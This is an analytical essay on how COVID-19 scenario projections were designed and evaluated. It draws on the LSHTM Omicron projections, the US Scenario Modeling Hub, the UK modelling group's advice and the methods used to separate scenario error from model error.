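Mobility data improved short forecasts. A simple statistical model in Paltra and colleagues' review made 10-day forecasts for 80 countries. It related each day's growth in cases to mobility over the previous 21 days, with no assumptions about the incubation period or R₀. For Los Angeles, it forecast 12,650 cases by 15 April 2020 with mobility data and 30,716 without. The actual number was 10,496. In local forecasts, mobility data reduced the median error after ten days from 168% to 13% in Italy and from 79% to 21% in the United States. In China, the error was about 130% with or without mobility data.

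This tool is useful for an official without a modelling team. But like the short forecasts from CoviHawkes, its results depend mostly on movement that phones have already recorded, so they give little support to projections from a proxy period. The Los Angeles forecast also dates from April 2020, when mobility was still a good guide to transmission in most countries. *Evaluating the policy of closing bars and restaurants in Cataluña* describes an American team that found a strong link between mobility and case growth up to 20 April 2020. When the team extended its data to September, it found no link after April.

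Modellers can update the link between behaviour and spread as new data arrive. Nouvellet and colleagues allowed it to change once per country, and Djaafara and colleagues let it vary continuously in Java. This corrects for new precautions even if modellers haven't identified them. But deaths follow infection by about 19 days on average, so modellers who fit to deaths cannot detect a change in the link for several weeks.

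Updating is also least reliable for projecting a lockdown. By 25 October 2020, mobility in the median country was 14% below its baseline, compared with 63% at its lowest point in the spring. Data from that autumn could show how R responded to small changes in movement, but to project a strict lockdown, a modeller had to extend the new relationship to levels of movement that most countries had not seen since the spring, when the old relationship still held.

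## What the stated assumptions do

Every scenario projection has the form "if A, then B", where A is a set of conditions and B is an outcome such as the number of deaths. The claim is only as definite as the description of A. For example, "If the lockdown returns, 20,000 people will catch the virus next month" doesn't specify how strict the lockdown is, when it starts or how well people follow it. Two modellers could assume different details and get very different numbers from the same stated condition.

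### What A has to include

*Projected epidemiological consequences of the Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variant in England* (Barnard, Davies and colleagues, 2021) described A in unusual detail. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) team projected hospital admissions and deaths for the winter of 2021–22. To model the return of earlier restrictions, they set movement to the level Google had recorded under equivalent restrictions in early 2021. One scenario brought back Step 1 of that year's "roadmap" out of lockdown, when schools were open but most other restrictions remained.

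The table lists the main assumptions of that scenario. The assumption about season comes from *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021) by SPI-M-O, the group of modellers that advised the UK government.

| What A must fix | Assumption in the Step 1 scenario |
|---|---|
| Rules | Step 1 of the roadmap, plus masks in shops and on public transport |
| Compliance | People move as much as they did under Step 1 in 2021 |
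| Start and end dates | 2 January to 30 April 2022 |
| Later policy | No restrictions after 30 April |
| Variants | Omicron replaces Delta and is equally severe in people without immunity |
| Vaccination | 500,000 boosters a day from 15 December, oldest people first |
| Immunity | Past infection protects as well as two Pfizer or Moderna doses |
| Season | Transmission varies by 20% between its peak and trough |
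| Testing | No new programme of mass testing |

Changing one assumption can greatly change the result. According to a UK government paper, modellers at the University of Warwick estimated that a return to Step 2, the next and looser stage of the roadmap, would reduce deaths by 39% if it ran from 28 December to 28 March, but by only 18% if it ended on 15 January.

A projection's totals also depend on their end date, as with England's first lockdown. LSHTM's totals end on 30 April, when the modelled restrictions end, so they exclude the larger waves that followed stricter restrictions in the model.

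Assumptions about immunity matter more in longer projections. *Modelling the medium-term dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, a later study of England, found that any resurgence in late 2022 depended largely on how immunity waned. Testing matters most if B is a number of reported cases.

### How the US hub designs scenarios

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub sets some of the assumptions for all its teams and lets each team choose the rest. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined optimistic and pessimistic levels of two factors, such as vaccination and the strength of restrictions. The organisers usually chose levels that they expected the real value to fall between. Developing the scenarios with modelling teams and public health agencies took a median of about a month, according to Runge and colleagues. Between four and nine teams then made projections with their own models, and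 the hub combined the results for each scenario.

Without shared assumptions, nobody could tell whether two teams' results differed because of their models or because one expected more people to get vaccinated. But if the organisers fixed everything, they would lose much of the benefit of using several models. When teams choose some assumptions themselves, their disagreement gives some idea of how uncertain those assumptions are.

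### A round that varied restrictions

The hub's fourth round covered April to September 2021. *Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths* (Borchering, Viboud and colleagues, 2021) describes how six teams combined high or low vaccination with a moderate or large decline in restrictions and precautions. Each team in effect used March 2021 as a proxy period, estimating adherence in that month and then reducing it steadily until it was 50% or 80% lower in September.

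The same instruction could mean different things in different models. Suppose two teams both estimate an R of 0.9 in March, but one thinks that restrictions and precautions are cutting transmission by 40%, and the other thinks 60%. Leaving vaccination aside, they would project:

| Estimated cut in March | R in March | R in September after a 50% decline | R in September after an 80% decline |
|---|---|---|---|
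| 40% | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| 60% | 0.90 | 1.58 | 1.98 |

Both teams follow the scenario exactly and agree with the March data, but they project very different epidemics.

"Adherence" also combined official rules with people's own behaviour, so a governor could not use the results to predict the effect of lifting a mask mandate. Restrictions declined in all four scenarios, so the results did not cover what would happen if they stayed at their March level.

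The projections showed national cases rising through May and falling sharply by July in every scenario. Weekly deaths peaked at 7,000 to 11,100. Keeping more restrictions reduced cases and deaths at both levels of vaccination but made a larger difference when vaccination was low, a pattern that was visible only because the scenarios varied vaccination as well as restrictions.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

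The round contained assumptions that the scenario set, assumptions that it left to the modellers, and others that nobody stated. Mistakes in them show up in different places:

| Who chose it | Example | Where a mistake shows up |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario's designers | Alpha is 50% more transmissible than earlier variants | In every team's projection |
| Each modelling team | How well vaccines prevent infection and transmission | In differences between teams |
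| Nobody | No variant more transmissible than Alpha will spread | Nowhere, until such a variant spreads |

Borchering and colleagues acknowledged in their May paper that the scenarios included no new variant besides Alpha. According to Howerton and colleagues, Delta accounted for more than half of US infections by late June. Six teams with different models had all left Delta out, so the differences among their projections did not reflect its possible effect.

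### Choosing scenarios for a decision

Runge and colleagues recommend first identifying the question the scenarios should answer and who is asking it. They distinguish factors that a decision-maker controls from uncertain factors that nobody controls. For scenarios meant to inform a decision, they favour combining at least one of each, to see whether the best option depends on the uncertain factor. For example, if closing schools works better than closing bars only when children spread the virus readily, a government choosing between them should try to find out how readily children do so.

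Six of the hub's first 17 rounds had this design, and the uncertain factor did not change which option was better in any of them. That is reassuring for officials, but Runge and colleagues wonder whether the hub chose the uncertainties that mattered most to the decisions.

The same factor can be a decision for one reader and an uncertainty for another. The fourth round varied vaccination and restrictions, which public health agencies could influence but a hospital manager could only prepare for. Runge and colleagues also suggest choosing factors that someone can measure later. The hub could not assess its assumptions about restrictions in its own evaluation.

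### England's Omicron projections

Barnard and colleagues combined possible restrictions with two uncertain factors, how well Omicron escaped existing immunity and how well boosters worked against it. Runge and colleagues later recommended much the same approach. The projections below assume no restrictions beyond "Plan B", the measures England introduced in December 2021, which included masks, working from home and entry checks at nightclubs and large venues.

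| Immune escape | Booster effectiveness | Peak daily admissions | Deaths, 1 December to 30 April (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 2,410 | 24,700 (19,500 to 28,700) |
| Low | Low | 4,350 | 45,400 (38,600 to 50,900) |
| High | High | 4,500 | 47,100 (37,100 to 52,800) |
| High | Low | 7,190 | 74,800 (63,500 to 82,900) |

The team assumed in all four scenarios that Omicron was as severe as Delta in a person with no immunity. The average Omicron infection was still milder in the model, because more of the people infected had some immunity. The team also assumed that people would keep moving about as they had in late November unless new rules stopped them.

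SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* combined LSHTM's results with Warwick's. The government kept to Plan B. The last row gives the highest seven-day averages in January 2022, taken from *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*.

| Restrictions | Peak daily admissions | Peak daily deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B only | 3,000 to 10,000 | 600 to 6,000 |
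| Equivalent to Step 2 | 3,000 to 7,000 | 500 to 3,000 |
| Equivalent to Step 1 | 1,500 to 5,000 | 200 to 2,000 |
| Actual outcome under Plan B | 2,040 | 253 |

Both outcomes were below the whole range for Plan B. LSHTM's most optimistic scenario was more accurate for admissions, with a 95% interval of 1,760 to 3,570 for the peak.

### Nelson and Medley

On Twitter on 18 December, Fraser Nelson, editor of The Spectator, asked Graham Medley, the chair of the modelling group, why the modellers had not included a scenario in which Omicron was mild and hospitals could cope. Medley answered, "We generally model what we are asked to model", and added that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision.

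The main evidence in Nelson's *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee* was a note from the bank J.P. Morgan, *UK government's COVID-19 advisor describes a bleak mid winter* (2021). It showed that milder infections would reduce the number of Covid patients in hospital at the end of January to a third of the previous winter's peak. Nelson described this as changing one assumption, but the note changed two. Halving the risk of hospitalisation reduced occupancy to 56.7% of the earlier peak, and cutting the average stay from eight days to three reduced it further, to 33.6%. The result still seriously challenged the case for a lockdown, because the note started from LSHTM's most pessimistic scenario.

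Nelson's best argument is that if officials mostly request scenarios in which they would have to act, the range they receive will look too alarming even if every projection in it is sound. This holds whether or not Omicron was mild. Leaving the rules alone is also a decision, and a mild scenario is useful evidence for it. Medley's later evidence to Parliament gives this concern some support. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks* (2022), Medley said the worst outcome for the group's chair would be for the government to ask why nobody had warned how bad things could get.

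Warwick had modelled an Omicron with as little as 10% of Delta's severity, and SPI-M-O's table for 15 December drew on Warwick scenarios with 20% to 50%. Nelson was therefore right about LSHTM's paper but wrong to suggest that the official range ignored a milder variant. Medley's replies on Twitter obscured this. In *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, Freedman treats the critics' reading as a misunderstanding but says Medley had "created plenty of potential" for it.

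In The Spectator's *SPI-M modellers* (2021), Medley and five colleagues explained why they could not simply adopt the South African evidence. Patients there had shorter hospital stays and needed oxygen less often, but many had already had COVID-19, and the population was younger than Britain's. Waiting for better evidence was also risky, because if infections keep doubling every two days, a variant one-fifth as severe as another reaches the same number of daily admissions less than five days later.

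Omicron did turn out to be less severe. A later SPI-M-O statement, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, attributed lower death rates in care homes to this and to vaccines. But lower severity cannot fully explain the error in the projections, because Warwick had projected a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day under Plan B even at 20% of Delta's severity.

Medley told MPs that people had changed their behaviour on a scale previously seen in lockdowns, and that Omicron had a shorter generation time than the models assumed. Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*, also found that people became substantially more cautious in December. They concluded that early data could not have determined the generation time or severity.

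These two errors reinforce each other. LSHTM estimated that Omicron had a growth rate of 0.29 a day, which gave an R of 4.0 with a generation interval of 5.5 days. With an interval of three days, the same growth rate gives an R of roughly 2.3. If caution then cuts transmission by 40%, R falls to 2.4 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. By the standard formula for the size of a wave, 88% of susceptible people catch the virus in the first case and about half in the second.

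Most of the public argument was about severity, which Warwick had varied widely, but neither team varied voluntary behaviour. SPI-M-O stated that it assumed people would behave as they had under equivalent measures in the past. It also warned that behaviour could change the peak substantially in either direction, but its ranges did not include that possibility.

### What projection intervals leave out

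A projection interval covers only the uncertainty from assumptions that modellers vary within a scenario. LSHTM's 95% interval for deaths ended at 28,700 in the most optimistic scenario and began at 63,500 in the most pessimistic. Most of the uncertainty came from assumptions about immune escape and boosters, which differed between scenarios, so no single interval included it.

Even the full span from 19,500 to 82,900 deaths leaves out uncertainty about severity. If each Omicron infection had been half as likely to kill, the most optimistic estimate would have fallen from 24,700 to little more than 12,000. A reader who took the span to cover every likely outcome would have been badly misled.

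Intervals can also leave out major events that modellers already know about. SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections, 2 December 2021* (2021) excluded future policy changes and the Omicron variant, which had reached England the week before. The publication page lists these exclusions, but a reader who saw only the charts could easily miss them.

When several teams contribute, the interval depends on how the organisers combine their projections. Suppose one team's 95% interval is 10,000 to 20,000 deaths and another's is 40,000 to 50,000. Averaging the ends gives 25,000 to 35,000, a range that both teams consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities gives roughly 10,000 to 50,000, which preserves the disagreement. Borchering and colleagues took the median across teams at each point of the distribution, which can similarly hide disagreement. Their published range for the peak in weekly deaths, 5,382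 to 15,677, also covered only the central half of each scenario's distribution, so it was much narrower than a 95% interval.

### Why readers take a scenario for a forecast

SPI-M-O wrote "These are not forecasts or predictions" above its table, but the caveat was easy to overlook. A briefing released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry repeats the ranges and describes them as what keeping to Plan B "would mean". It mentions uncertain assumptions, but anyone who expected Plan B to continue would naturally read 600 to 6,000 deaths a day as a forecast. A scenario in which current policy continues is especially easy to misread because its main condition already seems to hold.

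Modellers' own wording can add to the confusion. Borchering and colleagues say their projections "should not be considered forecasts of the most likely outcome", but write in the same paper that increases in deaths and hospitalisations "are still expected". SPI-M-O's statement also contained real forecasts. The group called 1,000 to 2,000 daily admissions by the end of the year "highly likely", which it defined as a probability of 80% to 90%. The seven-day average was 2,040 on 1 January, just above that range.

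Newspapers then put the figure of 6,000 deaths on their front pages. Nelson reports in *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas* that Medley later told him the modellers had made sure the people they were advising understood the scenarios. That would not have helped the public, who saw the same numbers without the explanation.

### Probabilities, a central scenario or differences

The most direct remedy is to say how likely each scenario is. Greg Clark, who chaired the parliamentary committee, argued that ministers have to judge this anyway, and that an expert's guess is better than a layperson's. Medley replied that it would be wrong to base policy on the guesswork of a few people. SPI-M-O likewise wrote that the possible outcomes "cannot be given prior probabilities".

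Medley's three reasons were that nobody knew enough about the variant, the government's decisions or the public's behaviour. The government's decisions are the easiest to deal with, because modellers can give separate probabilities for the outcomes under each policy. Medley accepted that experts, given time, could have estimated probabilities for the variant's properties. Behaviour is harder to predict, but assuming it won't change is also a guess. Before the cabinet met on 20 December, Raghib Ali, a clinical epidemiologist at the University of Cambridge, advised a minister that the outcome would probably be as good as the best case or better. Ali's main reason was that people had become more careful in earlier waves. Clark has the better argument here, provided the experts also say how unsure they are.

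Assigning probabilities to scenarios cannot make up for a missing one, however. If LSHTM's four scenarios were equally likely, the expected number of deaths would be 48,000. Putting 70% on the most optimistic and 10% on each of the others gives about 34,000. No set of weights can bring the average below 24,700, the number of deaths in the most optimistic scenario. All four scenarios assume the same severity and no voluntary caution, so reweighting them cannot show the effect of changing either assumption.

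Naming a single most likely scenario is simpler but worse. British and Danish modellers both tried it in the autumn of 2021, and both were wrong. In Denmark, the peak was higher than the central estimate. Two misses do not prove much, but Medley objected, with good reason, that decision-makers would focus on the chosen scenario and forget the rest. If one scenario has a 40% chance and three others have 20% each, the most likely one will probably not happen.

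The Danish modellers found a better way to narrow the range. On 17 December they published scenarios in which Omicron was as severe as Delta or half as severe. On 6 January they compared both with the data so far and reported that the lower severity was more likely.

Modellers can also report only the differences between scenarios. SPI-M-O considered relative differences on which the models agreed more reliable than exact numbers. LSHTM's results for restrictions added to Plan B show why:

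| Added restrictions | Deaths prevented, most optimistic scenario | Deaths prevented, most pessimistic scenario | Share of deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 7,600 | 23,800 | 31 to 32% |
| Step 1 | 13,400 | 41,800 | 54 to 56% |
| "Step 0", the strictest option | 15,240 | 47,800 | 62 to 64% |

The restrictions prevent almost the same share of deaths in both scenarios, although the number prevented is 13,400 in one and 41,800 in the other. The share would also barely change if Omicron were half as severe, because deaths with and without the restrictions would fall by about the same proportion. But a government weighing a lockdown against the harm it would do needs to know how many deaths it would prevent and whether hospitals would cope without it.

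Errors about voluntary behaviour don't cancel in this way. LSHTM compared Step 1 with a winter in which people kept moving about as they had in November. Ali told MPs that, a month after the cabinet's decision, cases, admissions and deaths were not far from what modellers had projected for Step 1, although the government had never imposed it. If people had voluntarily made most of the cuts in contact that Step 1 would have required, imposing it would have prevented far fewer than 54% of deaths.

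## Why an outcome rarely tests a scenario projection

England's Omicron wave came close to what modellers had projected for Step 1, a policy the government never imposed. The match is poor evidence that the Step 1 projection was right, because nobody saw what Step 1 would have done. Most scenario projections are hard to test for the same reason.

At most one scenario in a set can come true. The US hub usually had four per round, so at least three-quarters of its projections described futures that did not happen. Even the closest scenario seldom comes true exactly, because governments change the rules early, vaccination runs faster or slower than assumed, or a new variant arrives. (Dublin and the English roadmap, described in the next section, came unusually close.) When a projection differs from the outcome, the model may be wrong, the assumed conditions may not have occurred, or both.

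### Scenario error and model error

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, write the gap as a sum:

Projection − outcome = (projection − what the scenario would have led to) + (what the scenario would have led to − outcome)

The first bracket is the model error and the second is the scenario error. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the scenario, so only the sum of the two errors can be calculated from the outcome.

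Suppose two models project infections for a month of strict lockdown, but the government imposes looser rules. The strict lockdown would have led to 20,000 infections, and the looser rules lead to 30,000.

| | Bad model | Good model |
|---|---|---|
| Projection for a strict lockdown | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Model error | +10,000 | 0 |
| Scenario error | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Visible gap from the outcome | 0 | −10,000 |

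The bad model looks perfect because its two errors cancel, while the good model's projection looks a third too low. Howerton and Lessler suggest adding the absolute values of the two errors, which gives 20,000 for the bad model and 10,000 for the good one. But this requires an estimate of what would have happened under the strict lockdown.

Errors also cancel in practice. In *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024*, Bi, Bandekar and colleagues (2025) compared their own projections with what happened. The table shows the combined scenario for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) that came closest, with the COVID-19 projection worked out by subtraction.

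| Virus | Projected hospitalisations | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | about 724,000 | 612,616 |
| Influenza | 210,000 | 215,667 |
| RSV | 95,000 | 178,000 |
| All three | 1,029,000 | 1,007,000 |

The combined projection was only 2% too high because an overestimate for COVID-19 offset a large underestimate for RSV. The RSV total exceeded 157,000, the upper limit of the projection's 95% interval.

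The COVID-19 projection was too high, and with the right assumptions it would probably have been even higher. The scenarios assumed that 52% of people over 65 would get a booster, but only 28% did, and none of them included JN.1, a highly transmissible variant that emerged in October. Both mistakes should have made the projection lower.

Bi and colleagues conclude that carefully constructed scenarios can help with planning even when their assumptions turn out to be wrong. That was true for a hospital manager who needed only the total for that winter, because the errors cancelled out, but there is no reason to expect them to do so again.

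### Which error a wrong assumption causes

How much of a miss is model error and how much comes from the scenario depends on what the scenario includes. Suppose a modeller projects the return of a lockdown using movement data from the spring of 2020. The lockdown returns, but people move more than they did then, so the projection is wrong. The miss is model error if the scenario was only that the rules return. If the scenario also included people moving as they did in spring 2020, it did not come true, and the modeller can blame the miss on the scenario.

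If a scenario's assumptions are loosely worded, modellers can excuse almost any miss. Howerton and Lessler recommend deciding how to treat such assumptions when designing the scenarios, so that nobody can use them afterwards to make the results look better. For a projection meant to inform a government, it seems fairest to count behaviour as part of the model, because a government can choose the rules but not how much people will move under them.

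### Projections that change the policy

A projection can also prompt action that prevents the future it describes, as in the earlier example of a government that orders distancing whenever a large outbreak looks likely. Critics may then call the projection alarmist, although the outcome gives no evidence about what would have happened without restrictions.

Government responses to projections also bias the record of past projections. Imagine ten countries that would each have 50,000 infections without restrictions. Modellers in five of them project 100,000, and modellers in the other five project 25,000. Governments impose restrictions if the projection is above 60,000, so only the five countries with low projections go without them. Each of those five has twice as many infections as its modellers projected. Someone who checked only those countries would conclude that modellers always underestimate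 epidemics, even though the other five projections were twice the number of infections that would have occurred without restrictions.

A projection that influences policy can prevent one of its own scenarios from occurring. According to Howerton and colleagues, two rounds of projections from the US hub directly informed the decision to recommend updated boosters to a wide range of ages from September 2022. Those projections may have been very useful, but once the government had made the recommendation, nobody could observe an autumn without it or check what the hub had projected for one.

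When a projection changes people's behaviour but not the rules, it is harder to tell why the projection missed. The official policy still matches the scenario, so the miss looks like ordinary model error. English newspapers put the highest Omicron projections on their front pages while people were becoming more cautious. The coverage may have contributed to that caution, but the infection figures cannot show how much.

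### How to score a range

Projections usually come as ranges, so evaluators need scores that account for the whole range. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval, ideally 95% for a 95% interval. Coverage alone is a weak test because modelers can raise it by stating very wide intervals, such as zero to a billion infections.

The weighted interval score also penalises width. For a single interval, the score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside. The penalty is 10 times the distance outside for an 80% interval and 40 times for a 95% interval, because a miss is less excusable when the modeller claimed more confidence. If 230 people enter hospital in a week, three possible 80% intervals score as follows:

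| 80% interval | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| 50 to 250 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 200 to 260 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Lower scores are better. The full score is a weighted average over many intervals, 11 in the US hub's case, and includes the error of the median projection.

The weighted interval score treats each week separately, so it can miss a serious fault. *Evaluation of stochastic trajectory-based epidemic models using the energy score* (Bay, Mu and colleagues, 2025) simulated epidemics and then shuffled each day's values among the simulations. The shuffled curves jumped up and down in a way no epidemic does, but they received the same weighted interval score as the originals. The energy score, which compares whole curves, was on average about 11% worse for the shuffled ones. The shape of the curve matters to anyone who wants to know how long hospitals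 will stay full. Still, the two scores usually ranked real influenza models similarly.

### Scoring only the weeks close to a scenario

The simplest way to reduce scenario error is to ignore projections whose assumptions turned out to be far from reality. Howerton and colleagues did this in the largest evaluation of epidemic scenarios so far. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub had produced nearly 1.8 million national and state projections of cases, hospital admissions and deaths in 16 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022. The evaluation covers the 14 rounds that the hub published. (One of the others was for practice, and Omicron made the other obsolete before its release.)

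The organisers had intended reality to fall between the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. The team first checked this, and it held for 14 of the 19 assumptions they could compare with data. New variants were the main difficulty. In half of the rounds, a variant not anticipated in the scenarios became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

Howerton and colleagues discarded all weeks after such a variant had passed 50% of infections nationally, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they compared each scenario's vaccination rates and variant properties with later data and kept the closest scenario. If they could not tell from the data which of two scenarios was closer, they kept both and weighted them equally. This left 31% of all scenario-weeks, where a scenario-week is one week of one scenario.

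The table shows how the hub's combined projection performed in those weeks. The last two columns give its weighted interval score divided by that of a simpler alternative, so a figure below 1 means the hub did better.

| Outcome | Coverage of 95% intervals | Median coverage of single models | Score against no change | Score against 4-week forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% | 0.54 | 1.48 |
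| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% | 0.42 | 2.04 |

The 95% intervals from single models were far too narrow, and more than half of outcomes fell outside them. Combining the models helped a great deal, but the combined intervals were still too narrow.

The scenario hub easily beat the assumption that numbers would stay at their latest level, but that is a low standard over several months of a pandemic. The other comparison was much harder because it used forecasts that the COVID-19 Forecast Hub had made only four weeks before each date, while many of the scenario projections were months old. Given that gap, an error score 1.4 to 2 times as high as the forecasters' is respectable. But the method favoured the scenario hub in one way, because Howerton and colleagues chose the closest scenario afterwards and the forecasters had no alternatives to choose from.

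The projections were less successful at anticipating turning points. The median projection was right 43% of the time about whether numbers were rising, flat or falling, compared with 33% for random guessing. It correctly identified only 24% of the increases, the periods when governments most need a warning.

### Which rounds failed

| Rounds | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | Alpha | Round 3 missed the rise, and Round 4 projected too long and large a wave |
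| 6 and 7 | Delta | Wrong timing and size, with the worst scores of any period |
| 9 | Delta, with more data | Better scores and trends |
| 11 and 12 | Omicron | Accurate over three months |
| 13 | Waning immunity and a possible new variant | Poor on every measure, and worse further ahead |
| 14 to 16 | Boosters and later variants | Waves of roughly the right size, less accurately timed |

The Delta rounds are the clearest evidence of model error, because the scenarios' main assumptions do not explain the poor scores. Delta's transmissibility was within the assumed range in both rounds, as was vaccination in Round 6. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection waned faster than the models allowed, that Delta differed from earlier variants in its timing and severity, and that people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer. The projections did still indicate that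 Delta was likely to cause a resurgence.

In Round 13, teams agreed on how long immunity lasted on average and how low it would fall, but not on how it declined over time, and some models were very sensitive to this. The teams also had little information when they fitted their models, because there were few infections.

Howerton and colleagues are not sure why the Omicron rounds performed so well, but suggest several reasons. Early data from South Africa had informed the scenarios, behaviour in the United States was fairly stable, and Omicron infected so many people with existing immunity that differences between places mattered less. The English projections for the same variant were much too high, partly because behaviour there changed.

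### The limits of choosing the closest scenario

The hub's evaluation does not separately test projections about restrictions. Several early rounds varied restrictions, but Howerton and colleagues found no data detailed enough to show which level had occurred, so they had to treat both levels as equally close to reality.

Errors also appear to have cancelled out. If the models were sound and the team had chosen the right scenarios and weeks, projections for those scenarios and weeks should have scored better than the rest. They did in only 24 of 42 combinations of round and outcome. In the other 18, projections that used less realistic assumptions or covered weeks after an unexpected variant scored at least as well.

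Howerton and Lessler, who both worked on the evaluation, later tested its method in a simulation. They invented 50 places and used several imperfect models to project the size of an epidemic with 30% or 50% of people vaccinated. Actual coverage varied between those two figures, so the nearest scenario was never more than 10 percentage points away. Comparing each outcome with the projection for the nearest scenario still gave biased estimates of model error.

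The bias arises because a place nearest to the 30% scenario had vaccinated somewhat more than 30% of its people, and so had fewer infections than that scenario would have produced. Even a perfect projection for 30% would look too high there. Similarly, a perfect projection for 50% would look too low in a place that had vaccinated 45%. Howerton and Lessler now recommend this method only when no better one is available.

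### Rerunning the model with what happened

A modeller can remove much of the scenario error by rerunning the old model with the conditions that actually occurred. For CoviHawkes, this would mean replacing the repeated average week with the movement that Google recorded in the autumn of 2021. If the model still projected a large wave for October, the fault would lie in how it converts movement and immunity into cases.

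By the time of the rerun, the modeller knows the outcome and may be tempted to adjust other settings as well. It's safer to store the code and data when publishing the projection, and let someone else do the rerun.

A successful rerun still tests the model only under the conditions that occurred. Suppose the government chose moderate restrictions, and two models reproduce the resulting R of 1.0. For a strict lockdown, one model gives an R of 0.9 and the other 0.7. Starting from 1,000 infections, they project about 350 and 28 infections in the tenth generation, and the rerun cannot show which projection is right.

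Howerton and Lessler propose two ways to evaluate a projection when the observed conditions differ from the scenario's, both using differences between places. An evaluator can rerun the model for every place, see how its errors change with vaccination coverage, and use that pattern to estimate the error at 30% or 50% coverage. Or, without rerunning the model, the evaluator can use outcomes from all the places to estimate what would have happened at 30% or 50% coverage, and compare the projection with that estimate.

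In the simulation, both methods were more accurate than choosing the closest scenario. Estimating the errors directly reproduced their true distribution in 14 of 20 comparisons, and estimating the outcomes did so in 10. The test favored both methods because the simulated data were perfect and the models had nearly the right structure.

These methods are harder to apply to lockdowns than to vaccination. They assume that the conditions in each place are unrelated to the model's errors there. But governments impose lockdowns where infections are growing fastest, and a model may also be least accurate there. A strict national lockdown also leaves little variation to learn from, because every region has the same rules at the same time.

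### Withholding a whole lockdown

The most relevant test of a projection from a proxy period is to withhold the data from an entire policy regime and use the model to project that regime. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* proposes similar tests for new forecasting models, such as training them on data from before Delta or Omicron and testing them on the period when that variant was dominant.

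England's second lockdown could serve as a test of a scenario projection. The modeller would use only data from before 5 November 2020, assume that people would behave as they had in an earlier lockdown, and project infections until 2 December. The model would include the new rules and their dates, but no data on movement or contacts after the lockdown began. This would test whether similar rules produce similar behaviour and whether that behaviour produces the expected spread.

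The modeller needs to withhold the whole lockdown period, because hiding only scattered days or the last week leaves data that show how people responded to the rules. The Singapore simulation had this weakness because its test covered only the end of each phase.

Davies and colleagues came close to a full test when they used Wales as a proxy for England before the English lockdown began. Nobody could have adjusted their projection to fit the result, and it overestimated the cut in R. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test of first-wave estimates in the third wave, and those estimates were also too high.

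Passing a test shows that a model can project an epidemic under one set of restrictions from data gathered under another, at one time and in one place. Most countries had only two or three lockdowns, too few for a run of successes within one country. A pass in 2020 would also be weak evidence for a projection in 2022, because immunity and the virus had changed by then.

### Comparing the order of scenarios

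An evaluator can check whether the scenario with the most realistic assumptions came closest to the outcome, which is easier than checking whether its numbers were right. Bay and colleagues compared the scenarios this way for the US influenza hub's 2023–24 round, which combined three levels of vaccination with two possible dominant strains, H1N1 and H3N2. H1N1 became dominant, and the three H1N1 scenarios scored best.

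That result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding. There were only two strains to choose from, so a hub whose models contained no information about the difference would have had an even chance of the same result. The hub did less well at projecting levels. For the scenario with H1N1 and typical vaccination, its combined projection did better than a simple baseline in 24 places and worse in 27. The baseline had an advantage, though, because it used data up to four weeks before each date, while the hub had made its projections months earlier.

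The ranking of scenarios can also change with the scoring measure. *The accuracy of forecasted hospital admission for respiratory tract infections in children* (Methi and Magnusson, 2025) evaluated four Norwegian scenarios for children up to age five from August 2021 to May 2023. "Continuous lockdown" used July 2020 to June 2021 as its proxy period, and "business as usual" used 2017 to 2019. The two "immunity debt" scenarios assumed that children who had avoided infection during lockdown would fall ill later, and one also assumed that babies had received fewer antibodies from their mothers.

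| Scenario | Highest monthly admissions (actual: 1,810) | Average monthly error | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 915 | 276 | 40% |
| Continuous lockdown | 367 | 371 | 47% |
| Children's immunity debt | 1,763 | 346 | 61% |
| Maternal immunity debt | 2,664 | 510 | 100% |

Methi and Magnusson call the children's immunity debt scenario the most accurate because its projected peak was within 3% of the actual one. But it put the peak in January 2022 instead of November 2021, and projected 1,763 admissions for January, when there were 359. The "business as usual" scenario had smaller errors in a typical month, although it missed half of the admissions at the peak. Methi and Magnusson also used a score that allows for shifts in timing, which favoured the children's immunity debt scenario.

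"Continuous lockdown" had the lowest average percentage error for children who needed help with breathing, even though Norway had eased its restrictions and the scenario's projection fell 93% short of the peak. Percentage errors are large when a projection is too high in a quiet month, so a scenario with consistently low numbers can have a low average error.

These scores measure how closely each scenario matched a period in which the lockdown did not continue, so none of them tests the projection of what a continued lockdown would have done. The lockdown scenario failed to match the peak mainly because of scenario error, and its projection could have been very accurate or very inaccurate for a Norway that kept its restrictions.

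### Combining the scenarios into one forecast

Once someone weights the scenarios and combines them into a single forecast, any outcome can count for or against it. Bay combined projections across scenarios in 10 rounds of the COVID-19 hub and reports that the combined forecast was well calibrated and performed better.

This is a fair test of whether the whole set gave a realistic picture of the future, but a weak test of any one scenario. In the earlier example, the projections were 20,000 infections under a lockdown and 100,000 without one. If governments never lock down, the forecast's record will depend on the 100,000 and the weights, so the 20,000 could be wrong by a factor of five without anyone noticing.

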